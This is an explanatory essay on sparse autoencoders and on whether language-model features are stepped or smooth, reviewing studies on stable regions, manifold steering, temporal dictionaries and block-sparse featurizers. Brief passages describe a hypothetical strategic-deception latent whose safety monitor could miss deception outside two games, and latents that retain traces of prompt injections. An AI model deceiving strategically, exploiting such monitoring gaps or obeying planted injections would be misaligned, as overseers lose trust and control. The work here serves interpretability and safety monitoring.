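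In one of the post's examples, an autoencoder might divide a curve in ten dimensions into 500 short segments, while the network itself approximates the curve with 100 directions, packed closely where precision matters and loosely elsewhere. The network is discrete too, but the dictionary divides the curve in the wrong places. In another example, the data lie on a complicated curve that the network doesn't use, because it processes the two coordinates as unrelated. A researcher who found this curve in the activations would have learned only about the data. The second example is equally a problem for manifolds, since a smooth curve, like a list of categories, can describe structure that the network doesn't use.

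A commenter on the post objected that the choice between "red square" and "red" plus "square" hardly matters, because a network doesn't think in English either way and people need a translation they can follow. The reply defending the post was that individual neurons would then do just as well, since they describe the activations without error. It added that a decomposition has failed if researchers have to consult later computations to work out which combinations matter. The post admits that it has no conclusive argument, but suggests using information from several layers or from the network's weights.

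Whether a unit comes from the network or the dictionary could matter for safety monitoring. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* describes a hypothetical autoencoder trained while a language model plays the strategy games Civilization and Risk. The autoencoder learns a latent that fires on strategic deception. In the model, the deception in these games comes from a broader feature for power dynamics, and the examples happen to cluster in one direction. The model has no separate feature for strategic deception. A safety team that monitored the latent would catch deception in the two games but could miss it elsewhere.

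## How can one tell whether a feature is stepped or smooth in the network?

A feature can be smooth in where its activations lie but stepped in how the rest of the network responds to them, or the other way round. For example, a network might spread its activations evenly along a curve while its later layers sort them into a few categories, just as a thermostat measures a smoothly varying temperature but only switches the heating on or off. Researchers have used four kinds of test, and each can mislead.

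| Test | Expected result if the feature has steps | Expected result if it is smooth |
|---|---|---|
| Density: collect many activations | Clusters with gaps between them | An even spread |
| Interpolation: move one activation gradually | The output hardly changes, then jumps | The output changes steadily |
| Rounding: replace each latent's strength with on or off | Little loss of performance | A large loss |
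| Use: change a single latent, or move along the curve | The single latent works as well | The curve works better, especially for values between latents |

### Gaps between activations

Gupta and colleagues ran a density test on weekdays in web text and found seven clusters after subtracting the effect of the preceding words. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* also reports seven clusters, arranged in a rough circle, in both the activations and the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B for questions such as "What day comes five days after Sunday?"

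These clusters are weaker evidence than they seem, because words are discrete. Every such question has one of seven words as its answer, so even a network that represents the week perfectly smoothly might produce seven clusters. Similarly, a researcher who prompts a model with 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees will find gaps between the activations because there are gaps between the prompts.

Small samples also produce gaps by chance. If n activations fall at random around a circle, the largest gap between neighbours is on average

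360° × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n

With 20 activations this is about 65 degrees, which could easily be mistaken for a boundary between two categories. With 1,000 it is less than 3 degrees.

A sample can also hide real gaps. Two equally large, bell-shaped clusters with the same spread merge into a single hump unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Averaging can hide gaps less obviously. Suppose a network could represent only 40 or 50 characters, and it represented 70% of 43-character lines as 40 and the rest as 50. The average activation would lie exactly where a smooth representation would put 43, although no single activation was there. Gurnee and colleagues plotted averages of this kind for character counts, so the smoothness of their curve doesn't by itself rule out steps, and a density test needs the individual activations.

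### Moving an activation gradually

In July 2024, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel found that GPT-2's output hardly responds to small changes around a real activation but changes quickly further away. Two months later, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied this effect in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the activations A and B that two prompts produce at their last token after the first layer, and replaced the first with

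A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. For each value, they measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in". As α rose, the output stayed almost the same, changed suddenly, and then stayed almost the same. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, while the output of networks with random weights changed almost in proportion to α. Results were similar in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

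Output probabilities can jump like this even when the underlying change is smooth. When a network chooses between two words, the probability of one of them is 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is the difference between their scores. If s rises steadily from −10 to 10, the probability goes from 10 to 90 per cent within only 22 per cent of that range and is nearly flat for most of the rest. Janiak and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring activations before the network turns them into probabilities. The difference in scores between the two leading words followed a similar curve to the activations, so saturating probabilities can't explain the result.

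Even so, the jump is weak evidence about continuous features. No scale runs from "very" to "in", so nobody would expect a smooth transition between them. Similar pairs, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", are more relevant, and for these pairs the output of the smallest Qwen2 model changed almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues infer that similar prompts share a stable region. But their plots divide each change by its final size, so they don't show whether the total change was small, as it should be within a stable region.

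Janiak and colleagues cite two follow-ups from the same month, by Giglemiani and colleagues and by Lee and Heimersheim, that connect these plateaus with work on sparse autoencoders. In their weekday study, Gupta and colleagues, including Heimersheim, later applied a similar test to a single concept and found that the later layers responded least near the seven days.

### Straight lines can create jumps

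If a network arranges a quantity in a circle, moving an activation in a straight line can produce a jump even if the network reads the circle smoothly. Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart on an evenly spaced circle of weekdays, so the straight line between them passes close to the centre. The activation's angle changes by only 12 degrees in each of the first and last quarters of the line, and by the other 130 degrees in the middle half.

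In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which letter comes four letters after M. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the averages of the model's output probabilities. For each pair of answers, they moved an activation from one answer to the other in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line.

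Along the curve, probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight line, it often jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and around the middle the model sometimes favoured words unrelated to the task. To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues compared the steered probabilities p with the nearest point q on the curve of normal outputs, using the distance

−ln(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

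which is zero if the two are identical. The middle columns below give the total distance along a path, where lower is better. The last two columns give the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the curve of outputs.

| Task | Total distance, along curve | Total distance, straight line | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
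| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

On average, the curve kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to normal. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow their own curve. The resulting paths resembled the activation curve more than a straight line did, though the match was much weaker for ages than for the other tasks.

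The experiments show that the order and spacing of the values along the curve matter to the network's output. They are weaker evidence that anything exists between the values. The curve goes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so steering along it was bound to produce those days in order. Between them, the fitting method fills in the curve of outputs with a mixture, and an output close to that mixture may be one the model would never produce without steering. The team also intervened at layer 28 of 32, where the model has nearly finished computing its answer, so a close match between activations and outputs is less surprising than it would be at an earlier layer.

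In another of their own experiments, they assigned arbitrary words to the 25 points of a square grid and showed the model a long random walk between neighbouring points. The model learned the layout from the prompt. Steering along a fitted surface then moved its predictions smoothly across the grid, and movement along one axis hardly affected position along the other. The grid has nothing between its points, so orderly transitions don't require a continuous quantity.

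The best evidence for smoothness comes from the small model trained on images of a car in a valley, because the car's position really is continuous. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activations of this model, which predicts the next video frame, between two car positions. Along the curve, the car in the predicted frames rolled steadily up the hill. On the straight line it became blurred, or seemed to be in two places, and then jumped to its destination. (They also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and distances in the output. But they calculated the output probabilities for position from the activations' distances to the average for each position, so the two were bound to agree to some extent.)

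Wurgaft and colleagues had to know the order of the values in advance. A follow-up, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), recovers the surface from the activations without labels. Two months before Wurgaft and colleagues' study, *Curveball Steering* (2026) compared curved and straight paths on synthetic data with adjustable curvature and found that the curved path's advantage grew with the curvature.

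### Stripes in a model of 3D objects

*Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim that a network stores a continuous quantity in steps. The team studied Dora-VAE, a network that compresses three-dimensional objects and rebuilds them. It represents each object by 4,096 points, with a vector of 64 numbers for each point. The team trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on these vectors, with 512 latents and an average of eight active at a time.

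Position in space is continuous and can be specified with three coordinates. Yet most of the latents fired in stripes along one axis, as if each marked a region rather than measured distance along the axis. To see how the network used them, Miao and colleagues chose 16 latents for each of 53,000 objects and removed each latent's contribution in steps of 5 per cent, for a total of 848,000 ablations. The error in the rebuilt object typically rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and the quick rise was steepest for the latents that mattered most. When they removed a latent for one end of an axis, parts of the object vanished there and gradually appeared somewhere else, without sliding across the space between.

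Miao and colleagues conclude that the network itself has discrete states. They suggest that training adjusts a feature's direction mostly on inputs where the feature is strong, which would gradually tie each feature to one place. They haven't yet tested this explanation on toy models.

The autoencoder could have produced the stripes by itself. A dictionary of 512 latents with eight active could easily divide a smooth curve into segments. Repeated stripes could also come from a smooth network. Dora-VAE receives the points' coordinates in a positional encoding, usually a set of sine and cosine waves. A latent that fires whenever a cosine wave is above 0.5 will be active for a third of every cycle, in evenly spaced stripes, even though the wave is smooth.

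The team's comparison of separately trained autoencoders also suggests that the steps come from the autoencoder rather than the network. After alignment, the average cosine similarity between matched latents was 0.42 for dictionaries of 256 latents, 0.30 for 512 and 0.21 for 1,024. One would expect better agreement if the network had a definite set of positional states. Miao and colleagues suspect that latents can tile the same positions in many ways, which would also be true if the representation were smooth.

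The S-shaped error curves are harder to dismiss, because they depend on how Dora-VAE's own decoder responds. But part of the shape comes from measuring squared error. If removing a fraction t of a latent changes the output by t times a fixed amount, the squared error grows roughly as t². Removing half the latent then causes only a quarter of the final error, so the curve starts flat without any step in the network. Squaring doesn't explain why the curve flattens at the other end, but saturation might. The decoder predicts whether each location is inside the object, and a confident prediction has little room to change further.

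The sudden reappearance of shapes is also ambiguous because removing a latent moves the activation in a straight line, which will usually take it off a curved manifold. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered the video model in a straight line, the car vanished from one place and appeared in another, but it moved smoothly when they followed the curve. Sudden reappearance can therefore occur even in a network with a smooth representation.

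Miao and colleagues checked for one kind of artefact. The point at which the error rises fastest varies between latents, and neither the latents' average strength nor how often they fire explained much of this variation. That check doesn't address whether the dictionary created the discrete regions. A more direct test, without an autoencoder, would be to slide a point slowly across an object and record whether the network's vector moves steadily or jumps.

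### Rounding strengths to on or off

Many latents are easy to interpret only when they are strongly active. In SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, one latent fired inside the documentation of Python code when its activation was in the top 70% of its range, but in many other kinds of text when it was weaker. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, therefore trained dictionaries whose latents could only be 0 or 1. They mainly used skip-transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feedforward block's output from its input, with a linear shortcut between the two.

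The binary versions reconstructed less accurately and damaged the model's predictions more when the researchers substituted them into it. Their latents scored better for interpretability on average, but in the small model this advantage disappeared when the researchers weighted each latent by how often it fired. Some binary latents were active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no graded latent was active on more than a tenth. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information from the weak activations had moved into these frequent latents. In a single run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the binary latents kept their advantage after weighting.

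Quirke and colleagues call the main result negative and suggest mixing binary and graded latents, since some concepts probably suit binary latents and others graded ones. The result suggests that activation strengths are needed, but it doesn't show what they represent. They could encode a continuous quantity such as temperature, the model's confidence, or a difference in scale that has no meaning to a reader.

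The loss also depends on how the strengths are distributed. Suppose a latent's strength, when active, is spread evenly between 1 and 3. Replacing each strength with 2 loses about 8 per cent of the average squared strength. If another latent's strengths follow an exponential distribution, with most of them small and a few large, replacing them with the best single value loses 50 per cent. Both latents are graded, but the rounding test would make the first look much closer to a switch.

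A small loss would not prove that the network has steps either. Twenty-four on-off latents, evenly spaced around a circle, can reconstruct it almost exactly even though the circle is smooth. A binary dictionary trained from scratch can make up for the missing strengths by dividing curves more finely. Rounding the strengths in an existing dictionary, without retraining it, would be a stricter test.

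An earlier experiment changed the network as well. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) added a list of fixed vectors, called codes, at every layer. They replaced each output of an attention head or feedforward block with the sum of the k codes most similar to it, so each code was either present or absent. They then trained the network further to let it adapt.

In a language model with 410 million parameters, using eight codes for each attention head reduced the accuracy of next-word prediction on Wikipedia articles from 50.5 to 46.7 per cent, about the accuracy of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. With 64 codes per head, accuracy was 48.4 per cent. The researchers could also steer the models towards a topic, such as stories about dragons, by switching on codes for it.

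Control was more precise in a small network that learned to predict moves between 100 numbered states. With one code per attention head and none on the feedforward blocks, 96.4 per cent of the moves it generated were valid, compared with 96.8 per cent for the original network. When the feedforward blocks also used one code each, this fell to 63.7 per cent. In the network with codes at both places, replacing the feedforward codes for one state with those for another made the network predict almost as if it were in the other state.

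This is good evidence that a network can work with on-off units, but not that ordinary networks do. When Tamkin and colleagues trained only the codes in preliminary tests and left the language model's weights unchanged, the results were significantly worse. The 100 states were also discrete to begin with. And a network limited to on-off codes might still approximate a smooth quantity closely by adding codes together, since a list of 10,000 codes has about 2.5 × 10²⁷ different combinations of eight.

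### Steering with one latent

If a latent corresponds to a unit that the network uses, raising its strength should have a predictable effect. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxBench* with 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. They asked each model to follow ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards a concept. A language model graded each response from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, adherence to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any one made the overall score zero.

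Prompting scored 0.894 on average, and LoRA, a form of further training that updates few parameters, scored 0.615. Steering with an autoencoder's latent scored 0.165. Two other methods also move the activation along a single straight direction, and both scored higher than the latents. Adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and ReFT-r1, a method Wu and colleagues introduced that learns its direction from labelled examples, scored 0.543. The latents' low score therefore comes at least partly from which directions they supply and how well their labels fit, and is not clear evidence against discrete units. Wu and colleagues attribute part of it to the automatic labels.

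Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better labels for the latents. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents whose activity matched a tag. They also favoured latents with a measurable effect on the output, and kept the best 50 matches. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as the LoRA result from *AxBench*, though still below prompting. Removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so matching on tags alone had found latents that influenced the model.

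The comparison somewhat favours the latents, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected the best matches, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from an existing list. Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen say another difference is that they tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, but Wu and colleagues describe tuning it for each concept too. The reply does show that some latents effectively control the concepts in their labels. Jørgensen and Hansen describe such steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking what a latent does than for running a product.

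Neither study settles the fourth test, because a topic like baseball has no intermediate values to steer to. Wurgaft and colleagues used ordered quantities, but compared the curve with straight lines between averages, not with latents. A fair comparison might use temperature and try to steer to 15 degrees with each method when the nearest latents respond most strongly at 5 and 25. It would also have to let those two latents change together.

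## Does treating each token separately freeze a process?

A language model's representation of a text changes as the text goes on. A sparse autoencoder describes that change with a separate list of feature strengths for each token. These lists are much like the still views that Bergson thought could never add up to movement.

The comparison with Bergson's photographs of a marching regiment is a weaker objection than it seems, because a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, has no continuous change between tokens for the autoencoder to leave out. The photographs omit the positions that the soldiers pass through between shots, but a transformer has no activation halfway between its fifth and sixth tokens.

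A token-by-token description can still leave out how each state depends on earlier ones. Attention heads copy information forward, and the autoencoder receives it mixed into each activation, with no record of its source. If a story opens with a shipwreck, the activation for "boat" two pages later may carry information about the wreck, but the list of feature strengths for "boat" doesn't show that the information came from the opening.

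### The assumption in the loss

Researchers usually shuffle activations from many texts before training an autoencoder on them. The order doesn't affect the standard loss, which adds up each token's error and penalty. A latent active on ten consecutive tokens adds the same penalty as one active at the same strengths on ten tokens from unrelated texts.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, restate this as a statistical assumption. Minimising the loss is equivalent to finding the most probable strengths under a model in which the penalty determines how likely each set of strengths is in advance. Adding penalties corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so for a text of T tokens

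P(z₁, z₂, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

where zₜ is the list of strengths for token t and every factor is the same distribution. Under this model, fifty tokens about botany give no reason to expect that the next one will be about botany too. The number of active latents also has the same distribution at the end of a text as at the beginning.

A rough calculation shows how much regularity this ignores. Suppose a "botany" latent is on for 10 per cent of tokens. If every token were independent, recording whether the latent is on would take 0.47 bits per token. If it instead stays on for stretches averaging 50 tokens, and its chance of switching depends only on whether it is currently on, recording it takes only 0.035 bits per token. The standard loss does not reward this reduction.

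But the assumption only describes what the loss favours in advance. If neighbouring activations are similar, the encoder will often give their latents similar strengths anyway. The assumption probably matters most when several sets of latents would reconstruct an activation about equally well, because the loss doesn't favour the set that was active on the previous token.

A tight limit on how many latents can be active at once causes a more definite problem. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations lie on a manifold with more dimensions than this limit, an accurate autoencoder must switch between different sets of latents even for nearby activations. For example, if only two latents can be active, each pair can represent only points in a flat, two-dimensional region, so a three-dimensional manifold needs many pairs.

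### How much do activations depend on earlier text?

To check the assumption, Lubana and colleagues measured activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on ordinary text. The number of dimensions the activations occupied rose steadily with position in the text, but stayed nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics didn't change over time. Correlations between neighbouring activations also varied with position. A TopK autoencoder activates a fixed number of latents for each token, so it may be increasingly short of latents as a text goes on.

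They also tried to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of the activations before it. With 500 earlier tokens, this accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance. If the variance were spread evenly across Llama's 4,096 dimensions, we would expect 500 random directions to capture only about 12 per cent. But activations from any two texts share some high-variance directions, so 500 tokens from an unrelated document might also do fairly well.

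Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. After a latent fired, later activations continued to point partly along its decoder direction. This lasted longer in real documents than in control sequences made of sentences from different documents. Adding a weighted copy of the latents' earlier strengths to a later token's reconstruction reduced the error, but using earlier strengths from a different document did not.

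This is good evidence that ordinary autoencoders lose information by treating tokens separately. Their reconstruction error includes information that their own latents encoded a few tokens earlier.

### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which processes each activation in four steps:

1. A linear map followed by ReLU converts the current activation and all earlier ones into lists of strengths.
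2. An attention layer compares the current list with the earlier ones and takes a weighted average of the earlier ones. The decoder turns this average into the predictable part of the activation.
3. The method subtracts the predictable part from the activation, and an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder describes the remainder, called the novel part, with a few latents.
4. The reconstruction is the sum of the two parts, and the sparsity requirement applies only to the novel part.

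For example, if two earlier activations are (5, 0) and (3, 0) and receive equal weight, the predictable part is (4, 0). If the current activation is (4, 3), the novel part is (0, 3). The independence assumption now applies only to the novel parts. The predictable part isn't a true forecast, because the method uses the current activation to choose the weights.

On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as a BatchTopK autoencoder, explaining 73 per cent of the variance on stories compared with 72 per cent for the autoencoder. To see what each part captured, Lubana and colleagues divided the activations' changes over a text into a slow half and a fast half, then compared each half with the strengths from each method. A similarity of 1 means the two had the same pattern.

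| Strengths | Similarity to slow changes | Similarity to fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Ordinary autoencoders therefore favour fast changes but don't miss the slow ones entirely. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable parts were also much more similar within an event than across events. Ordinary latents tended to group tokens by word, for example putting every "and" together.

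When plotted, the predictable part of a story follows a smooth path and the ordinary latents follow a jagged one. The activations were already jagged, so most of the jaggedness came from the network rather than the autoencoder. In a later version of the paper, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) report a measure of how much each path twists. For one children's story, it was 76.9 for the raw activations, 86.9 for TopK, 108.6 for ReLU and 2.8 for the predictable part.

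Some of the smoothness, however, comes from the new method, because an average over 100 earlier tokens changes very little when you add one more. The attention layer can shift its weights suddenly, so smoothness isn't guaranteed, but averaging over the past can make a process look more continuous than it is.

Lubana and colleagues also compared sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb, with unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarity between the verb and the subject differed between the two versions by 0.03 for the predictable part and by 0.39 for BatchTopK. They conclude that the predictable part reflects the correct reading. This seems too strong, because the model computes its activation for "man" before it reaches "the boat", and averaging over earlier words could also make the similarities more stable.

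An intervention provides more direct evidence. The model read a random walk through a network of nine words and learned which words were neighbours. When the researchers replaced the model's position in a plot of the predictable parts with another word's position, its predictions shifted as expected for four of the nine words. None of the other methods' strengths allowed this kind of edit. The success was modest, but it shows that the model uses some of the information in the predictable part.

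The method also has practical drawbacks. The predictable part isn't sparse, so a reader doesn't get a short list of latents for it. According to Luo and colleagues, the attention layer adds about a billion parameters at a dictionary size of 16,384. In a late layer of Llama, the novel part came to account for most of the reconstruction during training. Lubana and colleagues suggest that the model may discard context there as it predicts the next word. If so, ordinary autoencoders may suit late layers better than middle ones.

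### Latents that stay on

A simpler approach keeps the ordinary encoder and changes the training. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20 per cent of the latents for information that should last, such as the topic, and leave the rest for details such as grammar. (The later version of *Priors in Time* also calls its method a temporal sparse autoencoder, but the two are different.)

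The reserved latents have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and the full dictionary then has to reconstruct it better. An extra term in the loss compares neighbouring tokens. If s is the cosine similarity between the reserved latents' strengths on a token and on its predecessor, and s₁, s₂, … are the similarities to the predecessors of all tokens in the batch, including its own, the main part of this term is

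−ln[eˢ / (eˢ¹ + eˢ² + …)]

With two texts in the batch, a token that has a similarity of 0.8 to its own predecessor and 0.2 to the predecessor in the other text gives a loss of 0.44. If both similarities are 0.8, the loss rises to 0.69. The latents therefore can't lower the loss by staying the same on every text.

On Gemma 2 2B, the largest jumps in the reserved latents' strengths were smaller than those in a comparable group from an ordinary Matryoshka autoencoder (a score of 0.10 compared with 0.15). The remaining latents had larger jumps (0.15 compared with 0.12), and the overall score barely changed. The training seems to have separated slow and fast information into different latents rather than making the whole description smoother.

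Simple classifiers identified the subject of an exam question, and which question a token came from, more accurately from these latents than from ordinary ones. Steering with the reserved latents produced more coherent text, while strong steering with ordinary latents often made the model repeat a word. Explained variance was slightly lower than with BatchTopK, at 75 per cent compared with 76, and the interpretability score on Pythia 160M fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.81.

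However, the researcher's choices partly determine what the dictionary finds. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one instead of the one just before it, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 0.11, while accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10. Luo and colleagues later trained their own version. Their Gemma results agreed with the original, but on Pythia the reserved latents changed more abruptly from token to token than the others did, the reverse of what Bhalla and colleagues had found.

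The assumption that concepts stay active may also be wrong. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that latents for concepts commonly fire at scattered positions in a text. It instead trains SAEs on the average activation over a whole span. This average describes the span well but discards the order of events within it.

Luo and colleagues let training decide how long each latent should last. If a is a latent's new strength on a token, its stored strength h becomes

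h(t) = λh(t − 1) + (1 − λ)a(t)

where λ is a learned number between 0 and 1. Without new activity, the stored strength halves after one token if λ is 0.5, and after about 69 tokens if λ is 0.99. Reconstruction was about as good as with ordinary autoencoders. Most latents learned short memories, which suggests that treating tokens separately does little harm to them. The slowest latents carried most of the information about the current subject. They also retained signs of a prompt injection, a malicious instruction planted in text that an AI agent reads, up to 350 tokens later, by which point the signal in ordinary latents had mostly faded.

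No single design is best for everything. *Crosscoding Through Time* introduces dictionaries that span several positions in a text and reports that they beat both ordinary and other temporal designs on two of four real-world tasks. The dictionaries detected backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, at a 40 per cent higher rate than ordinary autoencoders.

Diffusion models generate images over a series of steps. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) compares several kinds of dictionary for these models. Using a separate dictionary for each step was the best way to locate when a switch occurred, with 63 per cent accuracy, compared with 35 per cent for a single shared dictionary and 25 per cent for guessing. But separate dictionaries have no latents in common, so researchers must match latents across dictionaries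 before they can follow one from step to step.

### The path of a story

In June 2026, Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* described a story's emotional tone as a path through activation space. In the underlying study, *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate a short story's happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust from 0 to 10 after each sentence. In one story, happiness fell when the hero dropped into a hole, sadness rose when he found frightened creatures trapped further down, and both changes reversed when he rescued them.

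Separately, the researchers recorded the activation at the end of each sentence without asking about emotions. A linear readout predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pairwise distances between emotions in the activations had a correlation of 0.92 with those in the ratings, although six emotions give only 15 distances to compare. Steering towards sadness also raised anger, a nearby emotion, and lowered happiness.

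Bigelow and colleagues call the paths relatively smooth, but they recorded only one point per sentence and drew the lines between the points themselves. This leaves out the word-to-word jumps that made the activations in *Priors in Time* so jagged. Each path is therefore also a series of snapshots, taken less often than an autoencoder would take them. The paths also don't show that a sparse autoencoder would fail here. A linear readout can recover each emotion's strength, so a single graded latent might follow the rise and fall of sadness quite well, if the autoencoder learns one in training.

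## Can the units themselves be continuous?

Ordinary sparse autoencoders spread a quantity with a curved representation over many latents, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* had to regroup those latents afterwards. Several newer methods still use a list of units but give each unit its own space.

### Blocks of directions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call their version a block-sparse featurizer. They start from the model in which an activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds, and add the assumption that each manifold fits inside a flat subspace of b dimensions, where b is small. A circle fits if b is 2, and a helix if b is 3. Leaving out the constant offset, the two reconstructions are

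sparse autoencoder: r = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

block-sparse featurizer: r = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

In the first formula, each z is one number and each d is one direction. In the second, each z is a list of b numbers and each D is a block of b directions. If b is 2, a block with the numbers (u, v) adds u times its first direction and v times its second, so it can produce any point in a plane. On a circle of radius 1, the numbers are (cos θ, sin θ). Their norm, √(u² + v²), gives the feature's strength, which is 1 everywhere on the circle, and the angle θ gives its position.

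Sparsity applies to whole blocks. Fel and colleagues assume that each block is usually off and, when on, is equally likely to be anywhere within a ball around zero. The most probable explanation of an activation is then the one that minimises

½‖x − r‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

The position inside a block costs nothing, because all positions are equally likely. (Their formula for λ includes the ball's volume, which depends on the units of measurement, so the form of the penalty is more trustworthy than its exact size.)

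Minimising this exactly would mean trying a huge number of combinations of blocks, so they propose three approximations:

- The vanilla version computes every block's numbers with a linear encoder and keeps the k blocks with the largest norms.
- The Grassmannian version also keeps the k largest, but the directions within a block must be perpendicular and of length one. Its encoder reuses the decoder's directions, multiplied by one learned constant.
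- The Group Lasso version penalises the sum of the norms and gives each block a learned threshold. It subtracts the threshold from the block's norm and switches the block off if nothing is left. With a threshold of 1, the numbers (3, 4) become (2.4, 3.2), which is shorter but points the same way.

None of these methods uses ReLU. If three blocks have the values (3, −4), (2, 2) and (0.5, 4), their norms are 5, about 2.8 and about 4. When only one block can be active, the first is chosen because it has the largest norm, and it keeps its −4. ReLU would set the −4 to zero, so a block of two perpendicular directions could represent only a quarter of a circle around the origin, and other blocks would have to cover the rest.

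The axes inside a block have no meaning of their own, because rotating them changes neither the reconstruction nor the norm. Fel and colleagues examine a block by running principal component analysis on its contributions and colouring each point by its position.

### A test on known shapes

Fel and colleagues tested whether blocks recover manifolds, using artificial data made from 128 shapes in a 128-dimensional space. Half the shapes were line segments, and the rest were curved shapes or flat disks. Each data point was the sum of points from four shapes. For each shape, they found the block whose activity best predicted when the shape was present, then measured how much of the shape's variance that block reconstructed.

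The three block methods scored between 0.93 and 0.97, out of a best possible score of about 0.99. A TopK autoencoder scored 0.53, even though it could use as many latents for each shape as the shape had dimensions. This autoencoder was the vanilla method with b set to 1, so its latents could be negative. It therefore didn't need opposed pairs of latents for the line segments, so such pairs can't explain its low score.

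The test shows the methods work when their assumptions hold. But the data were noiseless sums of exactly the kind the methods assume, and Fel and colleagues reported each method at its best settings, which would be harder to find for a real network.

### Curve detectors

The best worked example comes from InceptionV1, the image-recognition network with the neuron that responds to both cat faces and cars. Cammarata and colleagues showed in 2020 that some neurons in its early layers detect curves, each at a particular orientation, as Fel, Kowal and Byun recount in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*. Together, these neurons covered the full 360 degrees, but with gaps. In 2024, Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder on the network and found latents for most of the missing orientations, though each latent still covered only a narrow range.

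Fel and colleagues then trained a Grassmannian featurizer with blocks of 16 directions. When they showed the network synthetic curves rotated through 360 degrees, a single block was active at every orientation, and its contribution traced a closed loop. Orientation is a fairer test than the days of the week because it is actually continuous.

The loop resembles the curve (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ) with further waves added, rather than a plain circle. The wave that completes one cycle per turn accounts for 59 per cent of the variance, the second for 18 and the third for 12. The second wave has the same value when a curve is turned by 180 degrees, which fits an older observation that the responses of some of the network's curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees. The first four waves account for 96 per cent of the variance, which leaves little room for sudden jumps.

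To test whether the extra waves were noise, Fel and colleagues kept the first wave, replaced everything else with random noise of the same size, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third waves then each accounted for only 0.04 per cent of the variance, which rules out noise. However, as with character counts, narrow, evenly spaced responses add up to waves of this kind, so the waves may be another description of the narrow neurons' activity rather than a newly discovered property of the network.

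Fel and colleagues say that the division into many units is an artefact of the sparse autoencoder. That is plausible for Gorton's latents, but the neurons from 2020 are part of the network itself, and they divide up orientation too. The network's activity changes smoothly because neighbouring neurons respond to overlapping ranges of orientation, much as a few attention heads with overlapping ranges produced the curve for character counts. A block describes this smooth activity well but leaves out the individual neurons or heads that produce it.

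### How many dimensions does a visual concept need?

Fel and colleagues also trained 288 featurizers on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model from Meta, with blocks of 1 to 32 directions. Larger blocks always reconstructed the activations better, so reconstruction couldn't determine the best size. They turned to description length. In their version, the total for each activation is

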